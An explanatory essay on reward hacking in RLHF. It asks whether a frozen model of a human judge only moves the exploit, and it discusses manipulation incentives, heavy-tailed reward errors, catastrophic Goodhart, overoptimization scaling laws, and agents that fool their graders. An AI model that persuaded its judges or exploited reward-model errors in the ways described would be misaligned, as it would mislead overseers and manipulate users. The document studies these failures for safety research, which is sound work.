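# Whether replacing a manipulable human judge with a model of one only relocates the exploit

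## What changes when a model replaces the human judge

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge an AI system's outputs, and an algorithm trains the system to produce more of the kind they prefer. Developers use this method when nobody can write down a formula for success, as with summarizing an article or giving advice. But a verdict depends on the person judging as well as on the work, so a system can earn better verdicts by changing the judge instead of improving its work, for instance by shifting what the person likes toward what is easy to supply.

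One proposed remedy is to score the system with a fixed model that predicts what the person would have said. The system cannot change this model. The objection is that the system will exploit the model's mistakes instead, so the weakness has only moved. Whether the objection holds depends on which weaknesses the swap removes and which it introduces.

### The agent, the live judge and the human model

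The agent is the system in training. A live judge is a person who scores the agent and can be affected by its behavior. A human model is any learned or prompted system that stands in for a person's judgment, usually built to reduce cost. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) study tasks where experts can supervise well but only on a few outputs, so they train their models against proxy reward signals.

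The standard model of a human judge is the reward model. Developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response each person prefers, and train a network to predict the choice. The network gives each response a single score and predicts that people will prefer the one with the higher score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) built the reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by adding a single-number output to language models from the GPT-3 family.

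A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model that grades the agent's output against a list of criteria from developers, so it can work without the comparisons. The criteria can still come from human data. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) turns people's free-form remarks about an agent, such as advice not to click a disabled button again, into metrics for fine-grained behavior. A simulated user is a language model that plays the person's side of a conversation with the agent and sometimes also scores the agent. Developers make one by prompting a model with a description of a person or by training it on records of real conversations.

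### How a live judge creates an incentive and a frozen model removes it

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) informally defines a system as having an incentive for a behavior if the behavior increases the reward the system receives during training. An incentive in this sense is a fact about training, not about the agent's psychology.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define the idea precisely using causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, the utility it maximizes and other relevant variables, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. In their running example, the agent is a recommender system that chooses posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, posts and opinions together determine what the user clicks, and clicks are the utility. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over the opinions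 if choosing its effect on them separately from its other effects would change the expected utility under every optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the opinions, to the utility.

An agent has an incentive to control something only if its decision affects that thing and that thing affects its goal. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants good test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance and attendance affects the results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Illness among the students also affects the results, but the lecturer can't influence it and so has no incentive to control it. A live judge meets both conditions, because the agent's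 behavior affects the person and the person's verdict is the reward.

The recommender may earn more reward by making the user more emotional, since an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a similar case, simulated by Evans and colleagues, in which a recommender learned to polarize users with its early recommendations and then cater to the polarization, which brought it more consistent success. The recommender used Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error how much reward each action brings in the long run. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that the incentive to influence people depends on how much power the system has to do so. A live judge is therefore a worse choice when the agent is more persuasive.

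Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, instead of the user's actual clicks. The recommender's choice of post affects the prediction but cannot alter the model itself. The user's real opinions may still shift, but this no longer affects the reward. The recommender still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks, without which it would have no reason to recommend anything good, but this incentive also exposes the arrangement to the model's errors.

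Freezing the model is not enough for this to work. Everitt and colleagues add that the model must predict what the original user would click, leaving out any changes that earlier posts made to that user's opinions. They suggest training it on how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it individually. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that developers commonly fit user models to past click data, which already reflect how people's opinions changed in response to what they saw. A frozen model fitted to those data therefore predicts the clicks of people who have already been influenced. If people reacted differently to the recommendations, the data would differ, which would change the model's predictions and, in turn, the agent's policy. In that sense the agent is still adapting to how people can be influenced, although the diagram of the system contains no chain through the user's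 opinions.

An agent can also influence people in ways that nobody rewards. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend the remedy to any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples. The agent's reward for an action is then the return it would have received if those beliefs had developed as they would under some default action. This removes the agent's incentive to control the beliefs, but it may still change them systematically as a side effect of pursuing something else. The method is therefore safe only where accidental influence rarely does damage. Farquhar and colleagues compare the good case to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet.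 They also concede that, beyond effects over a single time step, experiments cannot in general identify the quantity their method needs, so designers must supply a causal model of how people change, which can also be wrong.

### Two identities

Four quantities describe any one thing the agent might do, whether a single answer or months of conversation.

- V is its true value, by the standard the designers care about.
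- H0 is the verdict of the person if the agent has not influenced them.
- H1 is the verdict of the same person after the agent's influence.
- M is the score that the human model gives.

The error of each judge then splits into two parts:

V − H1 = (V − H0) + (H0 − H1)

V − M = (V − H0) + (H0 − M)

Both lines are true because the H0 terms cancel. A negative number means that the judge rates the behavior above its worth. Both lines include the fixed human flaw, V − H0. The live judge adds the influence shift, H0 − H1, and the human model adds model error, H0 − M. Replacing the live judge with the human model therefore removes the influence shift, adds model error and leaves the fixed human flaw unchanged.

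The split needs a baseline because a person has to read a report to judge it, and reading anything changes a person a little. The natural choice is to let H0 be the verdict of someone who examines the output with the opinions and standards they would have had under a default action. Flattery that works immediately on an unchanged person then belongs to the fixed human flaw, while long interaction that alters what the person approves of belongs to the influence shift. Drawing the line elsewhere moves some error from one term to the other.

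A small invented example shows what the terms do once an agent selects the highest score. It has four options.

| Option | V | H0 | H1 | M | V − H0 (fixed human flaw) | H0 − H1 (influence shift) | H0 − M (model error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattering report | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow persuasion | 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 | −1 | −6 | 0 |
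| Meaningless string | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | −1 | 0 | −8 |

With the live judge, slow persuasion wins with a score of 9, and the designers get a true value of 2. With the human model, persuasion scores only 3, but the meaningless string wins with a score of 9 and the designers get 0, so the swap has made the outcome worse. If the designers then exclude the string, the flattering report wins with a score of 8. Its true value is 3, which is more than they got with the live judge but half of what the honest report offers. A more accurate model would not close the remaining gap, because the model already predicts perfectly how the person would score the flattering report, and the person's score is wrong.

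### The strong claim and the weak claim

The claim that a model of the human judge only relocates the exploit can be strong or weak. The strong version is that the swap achieves nothing, because the agent will gain as much by exploiting the model as it could by exploiting the person. The weak version is that the swap replaces one exploit with another, which may be smaller, easier to see or easier to limit.

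The identities alone do not support the strong claim, because they replace the influence shift with model error but do not imply that the two are equal. The example does not refute the claim for real systems either. If the designers could somehow keep slow persuasion away from a live judge, that judge would also end up with the flattering report, at the same true value of 3. The two judges differ in how hard it is to exclude the exploit. Someone can catch the string by showing it to the person, who gives it 1 where the model gave 9. Asking the live judge again does not catch slow persuasion, since 9 is by now that person's sincere opinion. However, a real reward model may have many such strings, and a designer who removes one may then encounter another.

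According to one argument in online debates about AI alignment, the remedy delivers only half of what it promises. An agent that optimizes the feedback a person would have given, had the agent not changed the person's preferences, does escape the problem of changed preferences, because it maximizes a quantity that it computes from a fixed model. An ordinary reinforcement learner, by contrast, maximizes a signal from its surroundings, which its actions can disturb. But on this argument, hypothetical feedback is still a poor proxy for what people value. What they say they want differs from what they later wish they had chosen, and neither matches how satisfied they report being at the time. In the notation above, H0 − H1 vanishes but V − H0 remains, even if the model has no error.

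Defenders of feedback reply that people who understand the main considerations are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases, where a mistake is not catastrophic, and would reliably reject a plan in which many people die. But the reader gives the flattering report an 8 because they have not understood what is wrong with it, and an accurate model of that reader will also give it an 8.

### How hard the agent searches

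Which option wins also depends on how many options the agent gets to try. The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward model may predict people's choices well on ordinary responses and still give its highest score to gibberish, because ordinary responses contain no such gibberish. This problem also occurs in real experiments. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* cites a result of Stiennon and colleagues, who optimized against a reward model and got some outputs that the model scored highly but human raters scored poorly. Overoptimization is the stage when the judge's score still rises while true value falls, and Gao and colleagues have measured in detail how it develops.

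The simplest way to optimize against a judge is best-of-n. The agent draws n outputs for the same prompt and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. This doesn't retrain the agent, so it can return only outputs it could already produce, and n directly sets the strength of the search.

Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far any method has moved an agent from its starting point. If the optimized agent produces output y with probability p(y) and the starting agent produces it with probability q(y), the KL divergence is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over the optimized agent's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical agents have a divergence of 0. An agent that always gives one answer, which the starting agent gave once in 1,000 tries, has a divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

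For best-of-n there is an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If the starting agent's outputs are ranked by the judge's score, and u is the fraction of them that a given output beats, then u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The winner, the highest-scoring of n draws, has density n·u^(n−1), because any of the n draws may be the winner and the other n − 1 must all fall below it. The average logarithm of that density over the winners is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 0.19 nats for n = 2 and about 3.6 for n = 100. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then to n = 60,000, about 10.

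The formula depends on how the judge ranks the outputs, not on the scores themselves, and it assumes no ties. A live judge and a human model that each choose among 1,000 outputs therefore move the agent equally far, and KL divergence doesn't measure whether the move was toward better work or toward a mistake. It does help show when a mistake becomes likely enough to matter. Suppose the starting agent produces the meaningless string once in a million outputs. The string has about a 0.1% chance of being among the draws when n = 1,000, and about 6% when n = 60,000. A designer who keeps n small will almost always avoid the string, even without knowing it exists. The same limit gives little protection against the flattering report if the starting agent routinely writes flattering reports.

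These figures do not carry over from best-of-n to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence, both to improve the agent and to overoptimize it, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. They also note that a very small, well-aimed change to an agent could alter its behavior substantially with little KL divergence.

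## Why search is drawn to a judge's errors

A judge whose errors average zero across all options still tends to overrate the option it scores highest. Each score is the option's true value plus an error. An option can score highest because its value is high, its error is high, or both, so choosing the highest of many scores also selects for large positive errors.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, where people estimate the worth of several alternatives and choose the one with the highest estimate. The online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three alternatives that are all worth zero, each estimated with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Although each estimate is unbiased, the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the person who acts on it gets, on average, 0.85 less than expected.

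Search is drawn to any judge's errors, because selection favors whatever raises the score. How much harm this does depends on how the errors are distributed, which can differ between a live judge and a model of a human.

### Normally distributed errors

Suppose value and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the highest of 1,000 scores averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Value and error have the same spread, so on average each makes up half of the winning score, or about 2.3.

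A perfect judge would have found an option worth 3.24, so the noise removes about 30% of the possible gain. Larger errors remove more. If they have a standard deviation of 3, the winner scores about 10 but is worth about 1. In both cases, more search still brings more value, but more slowly than with a perfect judge.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to discount high estimates, using a prior belief about how good the options are likely to be. In the example with equal spreads, this means halving every score. The correction removes the disappointment but leaves the scores in the same order, so the same option still wins. A correction can improve the choice only if it lowers some scores more than others, which requires knowing where the judge is less reliable.

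Independent, normally distributed errors therefore do not explain overoptimization, in which true value falls while the score keeps rising. Overoptimization requires errors that have heavier tails or that depend on the output in some harmful way.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Extreme values are still rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution. In this example, the values are still standard normal, but the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x² for every x above 1. The table compares the average winner under the two kinds of error.

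| Number of draws | Score, normal error | True value, normal error | Score, heavy-tailed error | True value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 18 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 56 | 0.08 |

When a judge's errors are heavy-tailed, searching for too long undoes the benefit of a modest search. Almost every score near 56 comes from an enormous error on an output of ordinary value, because a value even one-tenth that size is far rarer than such an error. An output that wins with a score that high is therefore hardly better than one chosen at random.

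Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider the average value of all outputs that score above some threshold. As the threshold rises, this average falls back to that of an unselected output if error is independent of value, has a heavy tail in a slightly stricter sense than the one above, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than value does. They use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the score can rise without limit and the designers gain nothing.

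Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward that is proportional to the agent's KL divergence from its starting point. They hope that an agent close to its starting point will produce outputs that the reward model scores accurately. In the same paper, Kwa and colleagues prove the more surprising result that if the starting agent's scores are heavy-tailed, there are agents that combine an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

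Suppose we change the agent so that, with the errors above, it produces outputs with errors larger than t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. These outputs add at least 10 to the average score however large t is, since 10/t times t is 10. For t = 1,000, the agent produces them 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the original agent is about 0.08 nats. For t = 1,000,000, it produces them once in 100,000 outputs, and the divergence is about 0.00015 nats. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the same change would give a divergence of about 10 nats however large t was. The agent that exploits heavy tails therefore behaves exactly like the original on nearly all occasions, and if true value is light-tailed, its average true value is no higher.

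This result holds even if error and value are not independent, but it requires the score to depend only on the finished text, as it does for a language model that writes one token at a time and receives a score at the end. It proves that such an agent exists but does not establish whether training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty the score and the divergence will more likely both grow, possibly along with true value. They are less hopeful when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, because an agent at that target can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting the quality of its other outputs fall.

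If value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty toward zero raises the true value of the optimal agent without limit. As in the normal example, the errors waste some of the search, but the rest improves the work.

Replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence in the penalty can also help, because Rényi divergence gives more weight to outputs that the new agent produces far more often than the old one did. Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average of p(y)/q(y) over the new agent's outputs, whereas KL divergence is the average of the logarithm. In the construction above, it is about 4.6 nats for both values of t, so making the exploit rarer no longer lowers the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this replacement and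 proves that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the average score for a broad family of heavy tails, in which the chance of exceeding x shrinks roughly like e^(−x^θ) with θ below 1. In the paper's experiments, which included attacks built from token sequences, stronger versions of the penalty kept the reward model's score closer to a reference reward than KL divergence did.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

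Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The Pythia scores on random text and the Starling scores on the chat model's text looked approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

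Random sampling rarely reaches the far end of a distribution, so they also ran an optimizer to search for token sequences with high reward. The best sequence it found scored only a couple of points above ordinary text, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. An agent that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and would gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. That is a very small gain for that much divergence, whereas heavy tails allow exploits that gain a lot of reward with little divergence. But the optimizer searched only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and these models are small by current standards.

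Developers can also rule out heavy tails by capping the score. A person who rates answers from 1 to 10 can never be wrong by more than 9 points, but a reward model's output usually has no ceiling, so a frozen model introduces a risk of heavy tails that the rating scale had ruled out. A cap is easy to add, though it can distort the goal where extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with capped rewards, which has no incentive to make a huge gain larger or a huge loss smaller.

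### Errors that grow outside the training data

If reward models have light-tailed errors, as these measurements suggest, and light-tailed independent errors are harmless, Gao and colleagues should not have seen true value decline. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that the errors are not independent of value. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the models Gao and colleagues used might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

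A judge can be unbiased without its errors being independent of value. In a counterexample from the same paper, value follows a standard normal distribution. The judge scores outputs perfectly when their value lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and makes normally distributed errors with a variance of 4 when it lies inside. The errors average zero at every level of value. Yet most very high scores go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, because outputs that deserve such scores are much rarer. Kwa and colleagues give the eventual value of the winners as 0. It is actually 1, because selection still favors the upper end of the mediocre range, but they are right that value stops rising however long the search goes on.

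If the judge's large errors fall on bad outputs, more search can lower the true value of the selected output as well as stop improving it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs. A good one worth 0.9 and a fair one worth 0.6 each appear 49% of the time, and a bad one worth 0.4 appears 2% of the time. The judge's score mixes true value with a spurious feature that is strongest in the bad output, so the good output scores 0.62, the fair one 0.48 and the bad one 0.64. Score and value are positively correlated across ordinary outputs, so the judge would look useful in a test.

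If we apply best-of-n to these numbers, a single draw is worth 0.74 on average. With four draws the average rises to 0.84, because the good output usually beats the fair one and the bad one rarely appears. With 100 draws the average falls to 0.47, because the bad output appears 87% of the time and wins whenever it does. None of the scores is extreme, but the judge makes its worst mistake where it has the least experience.

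Reward models have the same problem. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimization pushes an agent toward outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. The score then depends mostly on superficial features that accompany quality in ordinary responses.

As search increases, true value usually rises and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that under best-of-n, when true value is bounded, its average either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. When it rises and then falls, a designer who could measure true value would therefore have a single best stopping point, with no second rise beyond it.

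Without such measurements, the scores alone give only part of the answer. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes estimating how heavy the tail of scores is for each prompt and adjusting how cautiously to choose among outputs. But a heavy tail could come from outputs that really are exceptional. *Whether or Where?* (2026) therefore studies how an output's rank by score relates to its true utility within a fixed pool of candidates, which requires some independent check of quality.

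### An agent that aims at its grade

In all these cases the selection can happen outside the agent, as it does in best-of-n. An agent that looks for the judge's errors itself would be more troubling. In 2022, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout) and Garrett Baker argued against building such an agent in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*. They consider designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. Their argument has three premises.

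1. The agent's main or only aim is a high grade, as opposed to the thing that the designers wanted the grade to measure.
2. The agent searches widely and capably enough to find plans that the grader badly overrates, if there are any.
3. For every grader that people can build, there are such plans.

The agent will therefore carry out a plan that fools the grader. Turner and Baker illustrate this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. They compare a boy who cares about working hard with one who cares about how his model of his mother would rate his plans. The two boys behave alike at first, but as the second becomes more intelligent, he notices that the model gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near a gym teacher his mother likes. Eventually he finds that strange marks on a blackboard and a tilted head make the model return "10 million" instead of the usual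 8 or 9.

The boy never touches his mother or changes her mind. Turner and Baker stress that the grader doesn't have to exist physically and can be a function that the agent evaluates while planning. Their argument therefore applies fully to a frozen model of a person, which still has a highest-scoring input. One of their hypothetical graders is a group of simulated people who spend 5,000 years thinking about a plan. Turner and Baker expect that some plan would impair all of these people and make them give it a huge score.

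The objection covers only agents whose motive is the grade, not the use of a grader in training. Turner wrote in the comments that using an evaluative model to train the actor "seems non-doomed to me." According to a clarification from December 2022, the problem would arise for someone whose only goal in life was to find the plan they would rate as most enjoyable, but not for someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the most enjoyable.

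### Does training produce such an agent?

Reinforcement learning shapes an agent's aims only indirectly, by making outputs that scored well more likely and strengthening whatever habits led to them. If developers train a video-game agent to reach a coin that is always at the right end of the level, the agent may learn to look for the coin or just to go right, and it will score the same in training either way. An agent trained against a model of a human judge may likewise come to aim at the grade, at good work, or at something that usually accompanies both.

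The first premise is therefore an assumption about the agent, and using a reward model does not establish it. Errors in the reward model still do damage without that premise, because an agent that happens to produce an overrated output during training becomes more likely to produce it again, whatever its aims. But training alone can only strengthen outputs the agent has already tried. An agent that aims at the grade can also study the judge and work out an exploit it has never used.

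Critics of the essay have argued that giving the agent good values instead does not avoid the need for accurate grading. If designers want an agent to value diamonds but in training reward a plan that produced convincing pictures of diamonds, the agent may come to value pictures, and it will then pursue them as effectively as a grade-seeking agent pursues grades. Defenders answer that both approaches face the difficulty of putting the right value into the agent, but an agent that aims at grades also needs a grader it cannot fool. They add that values can be somewhat wrong and still lead to acceptable results, whereas a single badly overrated plan can ruin a search over all plans. The critics reply that both difficulties come from the problem of telling whether an agent's plans are good. In one long exchange, a defender still preferred agents that value the goal directly but agreed that the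 advantage is not obvious.

### Does the search reach the bad inputs?

Turner and Baker accept that the optimizer's curse can be mild or severe. A researcher who chooses among three projects while in a bad mood may choose the wrong one, but the mistake is unlikely to be disastrous. Their argument is strongest for an agent that considers every possible plan, and Turner doubts that capable agents will work this way. An agent that did would have to spend effort keeping its search from exploiting errors in its own evaluations, while people planning an ordinary task consider perhaps three options.

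Wei Dai, commenting under the essay, objected that an AI system that searches less thoroughly may lose to one that searches more. Dai also pointed out that people search only a little and still talk themselves into cults and mad ideologies, so dangerous ideas may be common enough for a limited search to find. Turner granted that this was some evidence that such ideas are more common than Turner had assumed, but held that an agent that understands the problem would steer away from plans likely to fool it.

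Another exchange in the comments concerned agents that sample plausible plans and favor the good ones, without looking for the single best. The optimal agent under a KL penalty is one example. It produces output y with probability proportional to q(y)·e^(U(y)/β), where q(y) is the starting agent's probability of y, U(y) is the score of y and β is the strength of the penalty. A rare output therefore needs a much higher score than other outputs to become common.

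How often the optimal agent exploits an error depends sharply on β, the weight of the penalty. Suppose a meaningless string has a starting probability of one in a million and a score of 9, and everything else scores 8. At β = 0.1, the optimal agent produces the string about 2% of the time. At β = 0.05, it produces almost nothing else. The penalty therefore keeps the agent away from the string only within a range of settings that the designers may not know. An actual training run may also stop short of the optimum, for instance because the string never appears among the agent's samples.

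*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, considers a main system that works with a weaker helper model. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper when the helper supplies the training signal, when the main system understands its own situation, and when it has more computing power to develop an exploit. The first condition always holds when the helper is a human model used as a judge.

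Training can also go wrong without reaching the judge's worst error. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyzes policy-gradient methods, which improve an agent by small steps toward higher-scoring outputs. A bad output that scores above the agent's current average but below the best output can hold the agent nearby and slow its progress. The designers then get poor work for a long time, even though the agent never discovers the most overrated output.

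### Is a robust grader impossible?

Turner and Baker are "pretty sure" that people will not find a grader that cannot be fooled, but they do not prove that none exists. They argue from simple cases, since a grader for making diamonds or planting flowers seems to them about as hard to secure against a very capable agent as a grader for human values. In a later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural." Asked whether a perfect grader would solve the problem, Turner said it would in theory but probably not in practice.

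The strongest objection to this premise is that a grader only has to be good enough that the agent in question can't find its errors. The required standard then rises with the agent's ability, so a grader that is safe against one agent may fail against a more capable one. Turner and Baker doubt that improving the grader and the agent together would work. Checking a plan is usually easier than devising one, but they think this advantage disappears when the plan's author knows how the checking works and writes the plan to defeat it.

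Wei Dai suggested that a careful grader could also refuse to grade. Given 5,000 simulated years, Dai would spend the first 4,999 improving the means of evaluation and return an error code if the plan still seemed unsafe to examine. Charitable funders face a milder version of the problem, since applicants write proposals to win money, and funders respond by making their evaluations harder to game. Turner answered that people have to guard against gaming because other people already have their own motives, but someone designing a system from scratch should not build in parts that are motivated to game its evaluations.

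Capping the grade does not solve the problem either. If no plan can score above 1, some good plans will reach 1, and an agent that finds one gains nothing by searching further. But Turner and Baker expect that many bad plans would also reach 1, and an agent that cares only about the grade would have no reason to prefer the good ones.

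## How far a learned judge can be optimized before true quality falls

Finding where true quality starts to fall requires measuring the true quality of an agent's outputs at many stages of optimization. Collecting that many human judgments is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a second model in place of a human judge.

### A model in the role of the person

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on people's comparisons, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. These proxies are the experiment's models of a human judge. They then optimized an agent with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and used the gold model to score the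 results.

The gold score is H0, the verdict of the uninfluenced person, and the proxy's score is M. The gold score also serves as the true value V, so the fixed human flaw is zero by definition and the entire gap between the two scores is model error.

According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the proxies are smaller than the gold model to imitate the real situation, in which even a large reward model is too simple to reproduce human judgment exactly.

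One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy and best-of-10, the winning answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With best-of-100, a sentence about a tornado won, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With best-of-30,000, a sentence about potholes won, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Gold scores for single prompts jump around like this, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

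### Two fitted laws and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized agent and the starting agent, and let R be the optimized agent's average gold score. The starting agent's average is 0, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold score. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their measurements:

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

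The constants a and b are positive, depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first and b sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh the improvement.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying many forms and keeping the ones that fitted best, rather than deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula must be wrong near the start of optimization, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

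For best-of-n, the slope of R is a − 2b·d, so the gold score peaks at d = a/2b, where it equals a²/4b. (a/2b is the position of the peak, though a caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) At d = a/b, twice as far out, the agent is no better than when it started. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the score peaks at 1 when d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | n needed | Average gold score |
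|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

An agent that picks the best of 22,000 responses does no better in true quality than one that picks the best of six. Losing the entire gain would take 24 million samples per prompt. Few people would pay for that many, so the expense of best-of-n helps guard against over-optimizing the judge.

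For reinforcement learning, the slope of R is a − b·log d − b, which falls to zero at the peak, d = exp(a/b − 1). There a − b·log d equals b, so the gold score is b·d. The gain disappears at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times the peak's distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 nats. At twice the peak's distance, the agent keeps 61% of its best gain, whereas best-of-n would have lost all of its gain.

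Because b appears in an exponent, small errors in estimating it shift the predicted peak a lot. In this example, if the estimate of b is 10% too high, the predicted peak is at about 13 nats instead of 20, and if it is 10% too low, the predicted peak is at about 35. But the curve is flat near its top, so stopping at either point still gives more than 95% of the best score.

Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to different kinds of error. Independent noise wastes part of the search, which lowers a. They attribute b mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and apply that rule to answers of any length.

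### What moves the peak

Larger proxies have a smaller b, and b changes smoothly enough with size that Gao and colleagues could predict the peak scores of different proxies. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's size hardly affects a, so a larger proxy helps almost entirely by having a smaller b. If b falls from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example above, the peak rises from 1.8 to 3.1 and moves from 20 nats to about 106.

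More comparisons also help, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. The comparisons also have to be new. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.684, compared with 0.693 for guessing, while training once on 8,000 gave 0.655. Surprisingly, larger proxies did not cross the threshold much earlier than small ones. Gao and colleagues mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this, so it may be peculiar to their setup.

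At any given KL divergence, an agent trained with a KL penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but the same gold score. The penalty only made the agent settle earlier along the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, and stopping training sooner could do the same. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also compared agents of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger agent started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. If this held generally, a model of a human judge would not become less safe just because the agent was larger. But two sizes are weak evidence, and a later experiment with language-model judges gave a different result.

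### Does the curve appear outside this setup?

The rise and fall could have been an artifact of using a model to judge true quality. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) tested this with crowdworkers, who supplied both the training comparisons and the final judgments. As the agents' scores from the learned reward model went up, the share of comparisons in which crowdworkers preferred their answers rose and then fell.

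The same experiment showed that a simulation can miss overoptimization. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 68% of the time, slightly more than another crowdworker did (66%). But when GPT-4 supplied the comparisons and the verdicts, no overoptimization appeared. *AlpacaFarm* attributes the difference partly to consistency. People often disagree with one another and with themselves, and a reward model learns less from inconsistent labels. Reproducing the human curve required several different simulated annotators and randomly flipped labels. Consistent labels don't prevent a decline, since Gao and colleagues found one with perfectly consistent labels, but they may make the peak appear later than it would with real people's labels.

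Copying people's inconsistency as well as their opinions makes a model of a human judge more realistic, but can make it less useful as a source of reward. Crowdworkers preferred the answers of an agent trained on GPT-4's more consistent comparisons to those of a fixed reference model 50% of the time. The rate was 43% for an agent trained on the noisy simulation and 44% for the agent before either kind of training. An agent trained on real human comparisons reached 55%.

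True quality also rises and then falls when the judge scores against a list of explicit criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), an agent was trained on rubric rewards for medical questions. Its gold score, measured on a separate medical benchmark, peaked at 31.2% around step 240. The gold score had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within the same 600 steps.

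### Training without a separate reward model

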